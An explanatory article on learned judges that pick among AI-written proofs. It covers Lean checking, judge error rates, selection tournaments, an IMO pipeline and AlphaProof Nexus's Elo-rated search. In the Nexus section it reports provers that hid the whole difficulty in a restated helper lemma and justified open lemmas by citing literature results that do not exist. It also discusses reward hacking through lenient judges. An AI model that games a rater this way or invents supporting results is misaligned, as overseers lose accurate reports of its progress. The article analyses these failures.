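# Learned judges for choosing among AI-written proofs, and how their errors can look like progress

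## What a proof judge is and where it is used

A proof judge is a language model that reads a mathematical proof and returns a verdict, which can be pass or fail, a mark out of seven, or a preference for one proof over another. Some judges are general-purpose models working from a prompt, and others have been trained further on proofs that experts graded. Judges are needed because an AI system often writes many candidate proofs for the same problem, a good share of them wrong, and someone or something has to decide which to keep. Human experts can do this, but they work slowly and have to be paid. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician whose team paid experts to grade AI solutions, calls the work "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

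A judge can be wrong about a proof. A checker, such as the program Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, but it can only read proofs written in its own formal language.

### Ordinary proofs and formal proofs

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language mixed with symbols, and they leave out steps that a trained reader can supply, so anyone checking a proof has to fill in those steps. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, note that the checking is often much longer than the proof, because the reader has to recall theorems and build small proofs along the way. They asked eight undergraduates to check four student-written arguments for the elementary claim that, for any positive integer n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. One of the arguments goes roughly like this:

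> Suppose n² = 3x for some integer x. So 3 divides n². Writing n² as n·n gives n·n = 3x. Hence 3 divides n.

The claim is true, and so is every line, but the last line does not follow from the lines before it. If 4 replaces 3 throughout, the argument reads just as well but its conclusion is false, since 4 divides 2² but not 2. The argument never uses the fact that 3 is prime and so must divide one of the factors of any product it divides. On first reading, four of the eight students rejected the argument, one accepted it and three were unsure. After a second reading and some prompting from the interviewer, two accepted it. Across all four arguments, 15 of the 32 first verdicts were right. In this small sample, the beginners went wrong by mostly checking details line by line and seldom asking whether the whole argument proved the claim.

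Lean leaves no room for that kind of reading. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes the mechanism. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, and a trusted core program, the kernel, checks the object. People and AI systems often write tactics instead, which are short commands that transform the goals still open until none remain, and Lean turns the tactics into the object that the kernel checks. Here is the student's argument in Lean:

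```
theorem three_divides (n x : Nat) (h : n ^ 2 = 3 * x) : 3 ∣ n := by
  have h1 : n * n = 3 * x := by rw [← h, pow_two]
  exact ⟨x, h1⟩
```

The top line states the theorem that if n and x are natural numbers and n² = 3x (assumption h), then 3 divides n. The middle line derives n·n = 3x, and Lean accepts it. Lean reports an error at the bottom line, the formal counterpart of "Hence 3 divides n". Showing that 3 divides n requires a number c and a proof that n = 3c, but the bottom line supplies x and a proof that n·n = 3x. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, contains the missing fact about primes, and Lean accepts a last line that uses it correctly.

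The writer could also put the word `sorry` there. This tactic closes the open goal, whether true or false, and lets the rest of the file compile. A formal proof with such gaps is a proof sketch. It can serve as a plan but is not evidence for the theorem, because the axiom behind `sorry` "can be used to prove anything", according to Lean's documentation. Lean prints a warning at each use, as the Mathlib Manual's *Control flow* notes, but a theorem can still look finished in the editor when the gap is in an earlier lemma it relies on. To find such gaps, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem. A complete proof should show no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

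A checker can verify a proof, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement is the right one. The largest recent example is an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, which Levent Alpöge released on November 20, 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, and programs checked the rest. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that the kernel replayed all 175,187 modules without rejecting any and that the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms.

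Checkers are software and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike in the bugs people found in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. The usual defence is to run several independent checkers on the same proof, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others. The communities did this for the Riemann hypothesis.

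### What goes into a judge and what comes out

A judge does not need the proof to be written in a formal language. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which the model receives a problem and a candidate proof, and sometimes also a reference solution and a marking scheme, which lists what earns or loses points. The model has to find the errors and give a grade from 0 to 7. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, it has to work out for itself what a correct proof would need.

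Nothing in this process guarantees that the judge will catch a bad step. It may miss the gap in the argument about multiples of 3, as some of the students did. The errors that AI systems make are easy to miss. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) lists circular reasoning, testing a few small cases in place of a proof, extra assumptions, and invented lemmas that sound plausible. Verdicts also vary between runs. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) ran three inexpensive judges four times on the same 200 proofs, and a single judge's agreement with human graders typically moved by about two percentage points from run to run. Grayzel writes that such judges "cannot certify that a proof is correct", and their verdicts are best read as predictions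 of the grade an expert would give.

### Four jobs

How much a wrong verdict matters depends on what happens next, and here the uses of judges differ a great deal.

A judge's errors do the least harm when it is used to steer a search. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that searches for Lean proofs of open problems. Its full version keeps a pool of unfinished proof sketches. Cheaper models rank the sketches by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system turns the rankings into Elo ratings, which help determine the sketches it works on next. A bad ranking cannot produce a false theorem, because the finished proof must still pass Lean's check. It does waste computing, in a search that cost a few hundred dollars per solved problem. It can also cause the system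 to miss a proof, because the team ended each search on the Erdős problems after 3,000 episodes, and the system may not work on a good sketch with a low rating before then.

In best-of-n, the system writes n candidate proofs and gives the user the one the judge prefers, so the judge's mistakes reach the user. One test set that Mahdavi and colleagues use has 29 competition problems with 16 AI-written proofs each, and only 14 of the problems have at least one correct proof. On those 14, a judge that chooses badly discards a valid proof. On the other 15, even a perfect judge will pick an invalid proof if it has to pick one. The user sees only the chosen proof, not the other candidates, which might have raised doubts about it.

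In training, a judge gives the reward. A model writes proofs, the judge marks them, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write the kind of proof that earned high marks. If the judge regularly passes proofs with invented lemmas, the model will write more such proofs, which is a case of reward hacking. If the judge regularly rejects valid but unusual proofs, the model will learn to avoid them. Training also needs a very large number of verdicts, which creates pressure to use a cheap judge. Grayzel paid $0.0016 per proof for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B and $0.162 for Claude Opus 4.7, about a hundred times as much.

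Judges also grade results for publication, where a wrong verdict can lead to a false score being published. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes the grading methods used by MathArena, a platform run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT. Lean checks the formal proofs in one of its tests. A judge alone grades another, which measures whether models reject false research claims. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, on which GPT-5.5 scored 98%, a jury of language models graded the proofs, and the team then reviewed every solution by hand because judges have known biases. This caution is reasonable because the olympiad has six problems, so with one attempt at each, giving a single worthless proof 7 points instead of 0 raises the score by almost 17 percentage points.

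### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge can pass an invalid proof or reject a valid one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which error it makes more often. The table below uses Grayzel's results for a majority vote of three inexpensive judges on 1,000 graded olympiad proofs, scaled down to 100 candidates. The judges were given a reference solution. A proof counts as valid if human experts gave it at least 6 points out of 7.

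| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs | 31 | 3 | 34 |
| Invalid proofs | 11 | 55 | 66 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

Five quantities follow from it:

- The base rate is the share of all candidates that are valid before any judging: 34 of 100, or 34%.
- The false accept rate is the share of invalid proofs that the judge passes: 11 of 66, about 17%.
- The false reject rate is the share of valid proofs that the judge turns down: 3 of 34, about 9%.
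- Recall is the share of valid proofs that the judge passes: 31 of 34, about 91%. It is one minus the false reject rate.
- Precision is the share of passed proofs that are valid: 31 of 42, about 74%.

People easily confuse precision with the false accept rate. This judge passes only one in six invalid proofs, but about one in four of the proofs it passes is invalid, because the candidates include twice as many invalid proofs as valid ones. The gap widens on harder problems. If only 5 of the 100 candidates were valid and the judge kept the same two error rates, it would pass 4 or 5 valid proofs and about 16 invalid ones. Precision therefore depends on the candidates as well as the judge, so a figure from easy problems does not carry over to hard ones.

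The rate of agreement with the experts is an even weaker guide. The judge in the table agrees with them on 86 of 100 proofs, but a program that rejected every proof would agree on 66.

A stricter rule raises precision but lowers recall. When Grayzel required all three judges to pass a proof, precision rose to 0.855 and recall fell to 0.777. The better setting depends on the use. Someone about to announce a theorem wants few false accepts, while a search that ends with a Lean check can tolerate many.

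### Why checkers have not replaced judges

Judges remain in use even though a checker is much more reliable, partly because people and models still write most mathematics in ordinary language, and turning it into Lean takes effort. The Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can now produce enormous formal proofs, but this is easier in some fields than in others. Tsoukalas and colleagues had most of their successes in areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where Lean's library is mature. Formal proving can also be expensive, and *Beyond Benchmarks* puts the cost of some recent systems at over $50 per problem.

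Translation also risks misformalization, where the formal statement does not mean what the original problem meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A faithful Lean version must add that the set is non-empty, which the ordinary wording omits. Without that condition the statement is false, because an empty set has no point where a maximum could be attained. Another version swaps two quantifiers, so that for every point y in the set there is some point x with f(y) ≤ f(x). This is trivially true (take x to be y) and has nothing to do with a maximum. Lean accepts all three versions as well-formed statements, and it would accept a one-line proof of the trivial one. In the paper's pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of the formalizations from a leading translation system differed in meaning from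 the originals.

Small conventions are enough to cause this. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which catalogues such errors in a collection of open problems in Lean, gives the example of Lean's natural numbers. They include 0, and subtraction on them never goes below 0, so 2 − 3 is 0. A statement that looks right can then be false, or far too easy, at a few values nobody considered.

Systems built around a checker often use a judge as well. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that answers mathematical questions with the help of Lean and uses a learned judge to decide whether the Lean statement matches the question. The system's guarantee is soft because Lean can verify the proof, but the link between the proof and the question is only as reliable as the judge.

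The last reason is that a checker gives no partial credit. Epoch AI, describing a benchmark of 100 problems by the company Vals AI on which Lean checks every answer, notes that a proof either passes or scores nothing. This strictness is a strength in a published result but a handicap when the proof is unfinished, because an argument with one repairable gap and a page of nonsense get the same rejection. A rejection also does not show that the mathematics is wrong. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a process that extracts an answer, translates it into Lean and searches for a proof, and any of these stages can fail even when the answer is right. A judge can give the repairable argument 5 points and the nonsense 0. Those points may be mistaken, but a system that has to decide which of its failed attempts to continue has little other information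 to use.

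## Picking one proof from many by scores, pairs and tournaments

When a system has written 64 candidate proofs of one problem and can show the user only one, a judge can either score each proof separately or read two together and pick the better one. Tournaments and hybrids build on these two basic operations, and they differ widely in how much compute they use and which mistakes they miss.

### The procedures and their costs

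The simplest procedure scores every proof and keeps the one with the highest score. A pass-or-fail verdict counts as 1 or 0. Because verdicts vary between runs, a system usually runs the judge several times on each proof and averages the results. With 16 judgements each, 64 proofs take 1,024 calls to the judge, which can all run at once because no call depends on another. Mahdavi and colleagues found that selection improved with more judgements per proof up to about 32 and then levelled off. Averaging only removes the variation between runs, so it doesn't correct an error the judge makes every time, such as overlooking the same invented lemma. Scoring also doesn't compare proofs directly, and it can end in ties.

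In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two proofs in one prompt and picks the better one. This can make errors easier to find. If one proof concludes that the smallest possible value is 6 and the other that it is 7, at least one is wrong, and a good place to look for the error is where the two proofs diverge. However, a comparison doesn't measure either proof on an absolute scale, so the better one may still be invalid.

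A knockout tournament pairs off the proofs, keeps the winner of each pair and repeats until one proof remains. Every comparison eliminates exactly one proof, so 64 candidates take only 63 comparisons, but a single error by the judge can eliminate a valid proof. Suppose that only one of the 64 proofs is valid, and that the judge picks it over an invalid proof 90% of the time, independently in each comparison. The valid proof has to win six rounds in a row, which has a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

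A tournament of all pairs compares every proof with every other and keeps the one with the most wins, so a single wrong verdict matters much less. In the same example, if the judge picks at random between two invalid proofs, the valid proof wins on average about 57 of its 63 comparisons and an invalid one wins about 31, so the valid proof almost always comes first. The drawback is the number of comparisons, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n proofs, or 2,016 for 64 proofs and 32,640 for 256. The extra comparisons help only if the judge's errors are roughly independent. An invalid proof that the judge picks over every other candidate will win either kind of tournament.

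Mahdavi and colleagues combine a knockout with scoring. They run the knockout until only a few proofs are left, then have the judge score each survivor many times and pick the one with the highest average. Cutting 64 proofs to 8 takes 32 + 16 + 8 = 56 comparisons, and scoring each of the 8 survivors 16 times takes another 128 judge calls, for a total of 184. The lone valid proof in the example now has to win three rounds instead of six, and it reaches the scoring stage about 73% of the time. The other 27% of the time, the knockout eliminates it and scoring cannot recover it.

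| Procedure for 64 candidates | Judge calls | Stages that must run in order | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 scores per proof | 1,024 | 1 | Direct contrast between proofs |
| Knockout | 63 | 6 | A second chance after one wrong verdict |
| All pairs | 2,016 | 1 | Low cost, and any absolute measure of quality |
| Knockout to 8, then 16 scores each | 184 | 4 | Valid proofs that lose in the first three rounds |

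The number of calls is only a rough guide to the amount of computation, since the judge reads two proofs for a comparison and one for a score. The number of stages matters when time is short, because a knockout cannot start its second round until the first has finished, however many computers are available.

### What selection gained in experiments

Selection can help a great deal. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) tested four selection procedures on olympiad problems. OpenAI's model o4-mini wrote eight proofs per problem and judged them, and human experts marked proofs as correct or incorrect. Elsewhere in the project, the experts could see o4-mini's summary of possible flaws in each proof. The team withheld these summaries here because o4-mini was also choosing the proofs, and its views might have influenced the grades.

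Without selection, 26% of the proofs were correct. Standard selection by scores raised this to 36%, and a tournament that compared every pair of proofs, allowed ties and fitted a rating to the outcomes raised it to 47%. On the 60 problems for which experts had graded all eight proofs, a knockout tournament did about three percentage points worse than comparing all pairs, or about two problems. Selection by scores stopped improving after five candidates, while both tournaments kept improving. No selector can exceed the share of problems with at least one valid proof among the eight. Dekoninck and colleagues plot this upper limit but don't state its value, so it is less clear how often selection missed a valid proof than how much it helped.

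In a second experiment, scoring beat tournaments. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had another OpenAI model, o3, write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025 competitions. Experts marked all 464 proofs from 0 to 7. The team's judge, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times on each proof, with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and takes the median mark. The proofs it chose averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for always choosing the best of the 16. Those chosen by a judge that gave only yes-or-no verdicts averaged 2.48. Knockout tournaments and tournaments comparing every pair did better than no selection but worse than ProofGrader at every number of candidates. Some of the procedures seemed to get worse as the number of candidates grew.

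ProofGrader leads partly because it is given a reference solution and a marking scheme, which someone trying to solve an open problem doesn't have. When the team removed both, the proofs chosen using o3's marks were much weaker.

The average mark also includes partial credit for invalid proofs. In this test set, only 14 of the 29 problems have a valid proof to choose. A perfect selector would collect roughly 134 points, of which at most 98 can come from those 14 problems. More than a quarter of the maximum is therefore partial credit for invalid proofs, and a selector can raise its average by choosing better invalid proofs without choosing more valid ones.

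Mahdavi and colleagues tried to settle the disagreement by running both scoring and all pairs on both sets of problems. They used two open-weight models as judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and repeated each experiment eight times. Which procedure did better depended on the model and the problems. Marks from 0 to 7 were no better than yes-or-no verdicts at finding valid proofs, though they were better at finding the best of the invalid ones. Yes-or-no verdicts probably did better here than in Ma's experiment because the team averaged 32 of them per proof, which gives a finer scale. Reference solutions did not improve selection. With 29 problems, one more success moves the result by 3.4 percentage points, so small differences between procedures are weak evidence that one is better. The results support using some form of selection much more strongly than they support any particular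 procedure.

The evidence for the hybrid is thinner. With GPT-OSS-120B, it got every answer right in all eight runs on the 2025 AIME, an American competition. But the AIME asks only for whole-number answers, and a bad argument can produce a right answer. For proofs, the team tried one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, chosen because it was at the limit of what the model could solve. The model wrote 256 proofs, a knockout cut them to 16, and the judge scored each survivor 32 times, which comes to 752 calls. The hybrid chose a correct proof half the time, while a baseline that used comparisons without this extra computing never did. This is encouraging, but it is only one problem, and the hybrid's advantage may come from the extra computing rather than the procedure.

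### A full pipeline at the 2026 olympiad

A recent NVIDIA system relies on scores throughout. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how it competed at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which has six problems worth 7 points each. The system uses three versions of the company's model Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, one fine-tuned on examples of writing and judging proofs, and one trained by reinforcement learning to write better proofs. All three work in ordinary language, without a checker, other tools or internet access.

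For each problem, the three versions write 128 proofs each, or 384 in total, using eight prompts that suggest different strategies, such as proving lemmas first or looking for a counterexample. The two specialised versions then each judge every proof eight times, scoring it 0, 0.5 or 1 and writing down what is wrong with it. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements give it a 1. If no proof passes, the system takes up to 16 of the highest-ranked proofs and sends each one, with up to eight critiques, back to all three versions. They write 192 revised proofs. The search runs for at most eight rounds.

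Judging the first round this way takes up to 6,144 calls per problem. Comparing every pair of 384 proofs would take 73,536 calls and would not produce a score the system could use to decide when to stop.

Once a version has written an accepted proof, it stops writing, while the others continue to the end of the round. A problem can therefore have up to three finalists, one from each version. All three versions then mark every finalist 16 times on the 0 to 7 scale, without a reference solution. The system submits the finalist with the highest mean over its 48 marks, or the shorter one if two are tied. This marking takes up to 144 calls. Comparing three finalists in pairs needs only three comparisons, so a small tournament could make the choice with far fewer calls. If the search accepts no proof, the system submits the highest-ranked one as the only finalist.

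Official IMO graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, one more than the cutoff for a gold medal. It earned full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The search judges' scores had implied a total of about 32. The team later had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 mark the proofs, and their marks also came to about 32. Both estimates were too high because the models gave more credit on Problems 3 and 6 than the official graders did. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot. If they are right, adding more marks from similar models would not have corrected the estimate.

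The run used 2.31 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and about 4,800 hours of computing on graphics processors. Much of this computing did not improve the submission, since the system had found all six submitted proofs within the first 707 million tokens. After the contest, the team let the search continue. It found no better proof for Problem 3, but more than eight hours in it found a better one for Problem 6, which independent mathematicians marked at 4 out of 7 without the official marking scheme.

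The team's tests on 30 other problems suggest that the variety of the candidates matters more than their number. With 128 first-round proofs per problem from the version trained by reinforcement learning, the top-ranked proofs earned 135 of 210 points from the three outside models. Doubling the number of proofs to 256 raised the total only to 139. Adding 64 proofs from the fine-tuned version instead took about as much compute but raised it to 159, because that version solved problems the other could not and so gave the selector better proofs to choose from.

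### How comparisons can go wrong

Comparisons also have weaknesses, which come from the form of the question as well as from the judge's grasp of mathematics. For example, a judge may favour whichever proof appears first in the prompt, or whichever appears last. Suppose that 64 equally good proofs enter a knockout tournament, that the judge picks the first of any two 60% of the time, and that the program always lists the lower-numbered proof first. Proof 1 is always listed first, so its chance of winning all six rounds is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. Proof 64 is always listed second, so its chance is 0.4⁶, or 0.4%. If the judge had no such preference, each would have a 1.6% chance.

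Shuffling the order makes the comparisons fair on average, but it leaves the individual verdicts just as unreliable. It is better to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only when the same proof wins both times. This doubles the number of calls, to 126 for the knockout and 4,032 for all pairs. When the verdict flips with the order, the system can treat the pair as a tie. If all pairs are compared, each proof in a tie can get half a win, but a knockout needs another rule to decide which proof goes through.

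Comparisons can also contradict one another. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even if each verdict is reasonable on its own. This can happen with three flawed proofs when the judge prefers whichever proof in a pair is better on two of the three points below.

| | Covering all cases | Calculations | Justifying lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof A | Best | Worst | Middle |
| Proof B | Middle | Best | Worst |
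| Proof C | Worst | Middle | Best |

A beats B on cases and lemmas, B beats C on cases and calculations, and C beats A on calculations and lemmas. In a knockout, the draw then decides the winner. If A meets B first, A goes through and loses to C. If B meets C first, B goes through and loses to A. If A meets C first, C goes through and loses to B. The user sees one winner and no sign that another draw would have changed the result. Ma and colleagues averaged their knockout results over several random draws, so that no single draw decided a published figure, but the result of a single knockout still depends on its draw. A tournament of all pairs would reveal the cycle, because each proof would have one win and one loss. Scores cannot form a cycle, since a proof with 5 points is ahead of one with 4 whatever the third one has.

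The most serious weakness is that a comparison has to produce a winner, even when both proofs are invalid. A proof that beats 63 invalid proofs has a perfect record but may still be invalid itself. Letting the judge declare a tie does not solve this, because tied proofs can be equally good or equally bad. Models also seldom admit when they have failed. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the model admitted it could not solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and all but five of those 114 came from o3.

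In a contest, it still makes sense to submit the winner even if it may be wrong, because a bad proof loses no points and may earn partial credit. On the Nemotron team's 30 test problems, the full system accepted a proof for 25. For the other five it submitted the highest-ranked proof, and the outside models gave these proofs 21 of a possible 35 points. Someone looking for a proof of an open problem needs a system that can return no proof. A system that uses scores can do this by rejecting any proof whose average is below a set level. The hybrid procedure can do the same because it ends with scores, but a pure tournament needs a separate test of its winner.

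## Using Elo ratings to steer a formal proof search

In AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's proof-search system, ratings only steer the search. Lean checks the proofs separately, a test that a pure tournament lacks. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full system on 353 open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that an open-source project had stated in Lean, and it solved nine. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Lean confirms that the proofs are valid, but it is much less clear how much the ratings helped find them.

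### Why pass or fail is too little to go on

In a search for a hard proof, nearly every attempt is unfinished, and Lean does not score partial progress. This is a problem for an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a pool of attempts and modifies the better ones. AlphaEvolve, an earlier system whose components Nexus reuses, evolves programs that it can score with a number, such as their running time, but an unfinished proof has no such number.

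Counting the gaps does not help much, because gaps differ so widely in size. Here is a sketch for the theorem about multiples of 3:

```
lemma key_step (n x : Nat) (h : n * n = 3 * x) : 3 ∣ n := by
  sorry

theorem three_divides (n x : Nat) (h : n ^ 2 = 3 * x) : 3 ∣ n := by
  have h1 : n * n = 3 * x := by rw [← h, pow_two]
  exact key_step n x h1
```

A proof sketch can have a single gap that restates the whole theorem, with n² written as n·n, even though Lean accepts everything else. A sketch of a hard theorem that leaves five routine calculations open has more gaps but may be nearly finished. Telling the two apart takes some mathematical judgement, so Nexus uses a language model to rank the sketches.

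### One round of the search

The user supplies a Lean file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Ten prover agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, then work in parallel on a shared pool of sketches. Each of them repeats the following steps:

1. The program picks one sketch from the pool to continue and two others as inspiration.
2. It writes a prompt containing the theorem, the sketch, and feedback on earlier attempts. The prompt can also show the ratings of those attempts. To encourage variety, the program sometimes adds an instruction such as to combine earlier ideas or to try something completely new.
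3. The prover edits the sketch, with up to 90 edits per episode, and Lean compiles the file after each one. The prover can also make up to five calls to AlphaProof, an older Google DeepMind system trained by reinforcement learning to prove statements in Lean. AlphaProof returns a proof of a gap, a proof that the gap is false, or a report that it failed.
4. The program checks that the prover has not altered the theorem and sends any remaining gaps to AlphaProof. If AlphaProof closes them all, a tool called SafeVerify confirms that the proof compiles and adds no forbidden axioms, and the search ends.
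5. Otherwise the sketch goes into the pool with its gaps.

Rater agents run in the background. Each one takes seven sketches from the pool and ranks them from best to worst. The team chose seven to balance the information gained per call against the length of the prompt. One ranking of seven sketches orders 21 pairs, which would take 21 calls in a tournament of all pairs. However, the 21 verdicts come from a single reading, so they share its mistakes.

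The raters use Gemini 3.0 Flash, which is cheaper and much weaker than the provers' model. A basic version of the system with Flash writing the proofs solved none of the nine Erdős problems. A judge can recognise a bad plan without being able to prove the theorem, but its rankings are best treated as rough guesses on problems so far beyond its own ability to solve.

### From rankings to ratings

The system turns the rankings into ratings with a Plackett-Luce model, which gives each sketch a hidden strength greater than zero. The model treats a ranking as a series of draws. Each sketch's chance of taking first place is its share of the total strength. The model then draws second place from the remaining sketches by the same rule, and so on. For three sketches with strengths 6, 3 and 1, the probability that they finish in that order is 6/10 × 3/4, or 45%. With only two sketches, the first sketch's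 chance of beating the second is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths.

In practice the strengths are unknown and the program has to infer them from the rankings. It starts from a prior assumption, under which half of all sketches have a strength below 1 and a few are very strong. It then draws 1,000 sets of strengths that are plausible given this assumption and all the rankings so far, and averages the values for each sketch. The rating is

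Elo = 1200 + 400 × log₁₀(mean strength)

A sketch with a mean strength of 1 therefore has a rating of 1200, and a tenfold increase in strength adds 400 points.

Suppose that two sketches have ratings of 1520 and 1505. The first has a mean strength of 10^(320/400), or about 6.3, and the second has 10^(305/400), or about 5.8. The higher-rated sketch should win about 6.3/(6.3 + 5.8) of their comparisons, which is 52%. Distinguishing a 52% chance from an even one with 95% confidence would take roughly 2,000 independent comparisons of the two. A search capped at 3,000 episodes is unlikely to compare one pair that often, so the order of two sketches this close is mostly noise. A gap of 400 points would be more informative, because the higher-rated sketch should then win 91% of the time.

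The program uses Thompson sampling to choose which sketches the raters compare. For each of the seven places, it draws one plausible strength for every sketch and takes the sketch with the highest draw. This favours sketches that look strong and sketches whose strength is still uncertain. If the same sketch comes up twice, the program gives the spare place to the sketch whose strength is most uncertain. A rater can declare two sketches equal, but the Plackett-Luce model does not allow ties, so the program breaks them at random.

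### From ratings to the next sketch

Only the 64 highest-rated sketches can be chosen for more work. The program rescales their ratings to a number q between 0 and 1, and then computes a selection score:

score = q + 0.2 × √(total visits) / (visits to this sketch + 1)

A sketch gets a visit each time the program picks it for a prover to continue. The total counts visits to all 64 sketches, and the square root applies only to that total. The rule is called P-UCB, and versions of it guided the search in Google DeepMind's chess and Go programs. Its first term favours sketches with high ratings, and its second adds a bonus for sketches with few visits.

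The table shows how the two terms combine when the 64 ratings run from 1320 to 1520 and the provers have made 400 visits in total. The square root of that total is 20, so the bonus is 4 divided by one more than the number of visits.

| Rating | q | Visits so far | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1520 | 1.000 | 39 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 1505 | 0.925 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.93 |
| 1320 | 0.000 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
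| 1320 | 0.000 | 9 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The unvisited sketch rated 1505 scores well above the much-visited one rated 1520, and so would even the lowest-rated of the 64 if it were unvisited. Once the total passes 100 visits, any unvisited sketch in the top 64 scores higher than any sketch that has already been visited. The search therefore soon tries any new sketch that enters the top 64, whatever its exact rating.

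The ratings have more influence on which sketches reach the top 64, and on how the provers divide their later visits. In the example, a top-rated sketch with 19 visits scores 1.2, slightly less than a bottom-rated one with two visits. So a wrong ranking among the leading sketches rarely does serious harm. Rating a promising sketch below 64th place is worse, because no prover will continue it unless its rating recovers.

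### What the raters valued

The prompt for the raters lists its criteria in order of importance. Strategy comes first. The raters should favour approaches that could extend to the full theorem, penalise brute-force computation, and preserve several lines of reasoning. The quality of the gaps comes second. A sketch may leave a routine technical step open, but not the central idea of the proof. A sketch with acceptable gaps should rank above one with no gaps and a dead-end strategy, and AlphaProof's failure to close a gap should not count heavily against a sketch. Logical correctness comes third, although the prompt separately warns against false statements and circular reasoning.

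This order makes sense for a search, where a false step in a good plan may be easy to repair. It also means a high rating was never intended to show that the mathematics is right.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then examined the top-rated sketches from a random sample of the problems that the system had failed to solve. In many of them, the provers had left the whole difficulty in one unproved helper lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, much like `key_step` above. This happened even though the prompts included instructions for the provers to avoid it and for the raters to mark it down. On several problems, the provers left a lemma open in the top sketches on the grounds that it was an established result in the literature, but the team checked and found that these results did not exist.

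The analysis covers only failed searches and gives no counts, so it can't show how often the raters made a bad choice. On a hard enough problem, all seven sketches in a ranking may hide the difficulty in one gap. The analysis does show that a sketch can lead the pool without making any real progress.

### Comparing agents with and without ratings

To find out which parts of the system mattered, the team ran four versions on the nine Erdős problems that the full agent had solved. The basic agent is a set of independent provers that edit a Lean file, read the compiler's errors and try again, with no shared pool, ratings or AlphaProof. A second version adds AlphaProof. A third adds the shared pool and ratings but not AlphaProof, and the full agent has all three.

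Each version with a shared pool had ten runs per problem, with ten provers per run. For the other two versions, the team made 100 attempts with one prover each, sorted them into groups of ten, and counted a group as successful if any of its attempts found a proof. The table gives the success rates on the five problems where the versions differed most. On the other four problems, every version succeeded at least 90% of the time.

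| Erdős problem | Basic | Basic with AlphaProof | Pool and ratings, no AlphaProof | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| 12(ii) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 125 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 138 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 152 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 10% |

The basic agent solved all nine problems, which surprised the team. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138 but only about half as cost-efficient on the rest. Its clearest success was problem 125, which had been open since 1996. The problem is about adding a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 to a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1, and how thinly these sums can be spread among the whole numbers. The full agent proved that their lower density is zero.

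That success can't be credited to the ratings alone, because the full agent also has AlphaProof, a shared pool, and prompts that show several earlier attempts, all of which the basic agent lacks. No two of the four versions differ only in the ratings. The closest comparison is between the basic agent and the version with a pool and ratings but no AlphaProof, and there the ratings don't appear to help. That version did not beat the basic agent's success rate on any of the nine problems, and it never solved problem 125. Adding the pool and ratings to an agent that already had AlphaProof raised the success rate on problem 125 from two in ten to five in ten, but lowered it on problem 152 from eight in ten to one in ten. If the two agents were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as the one on problem 125 about a third of the time, but would produce one as large as the gap on problem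 152 much less often.

The cost figures average only the runs that found a proof, so the full agent's cost on problem 152 excludes its nine failures. The figures also leave out AlphaProof, which cost about $60 per problem, although the team found that including it would not change the results beyond the margin of error. The comparison uses only the nine problems that the full agent had already solved, so it cannot include a problem that the basic agent could solve and the full agent could not.

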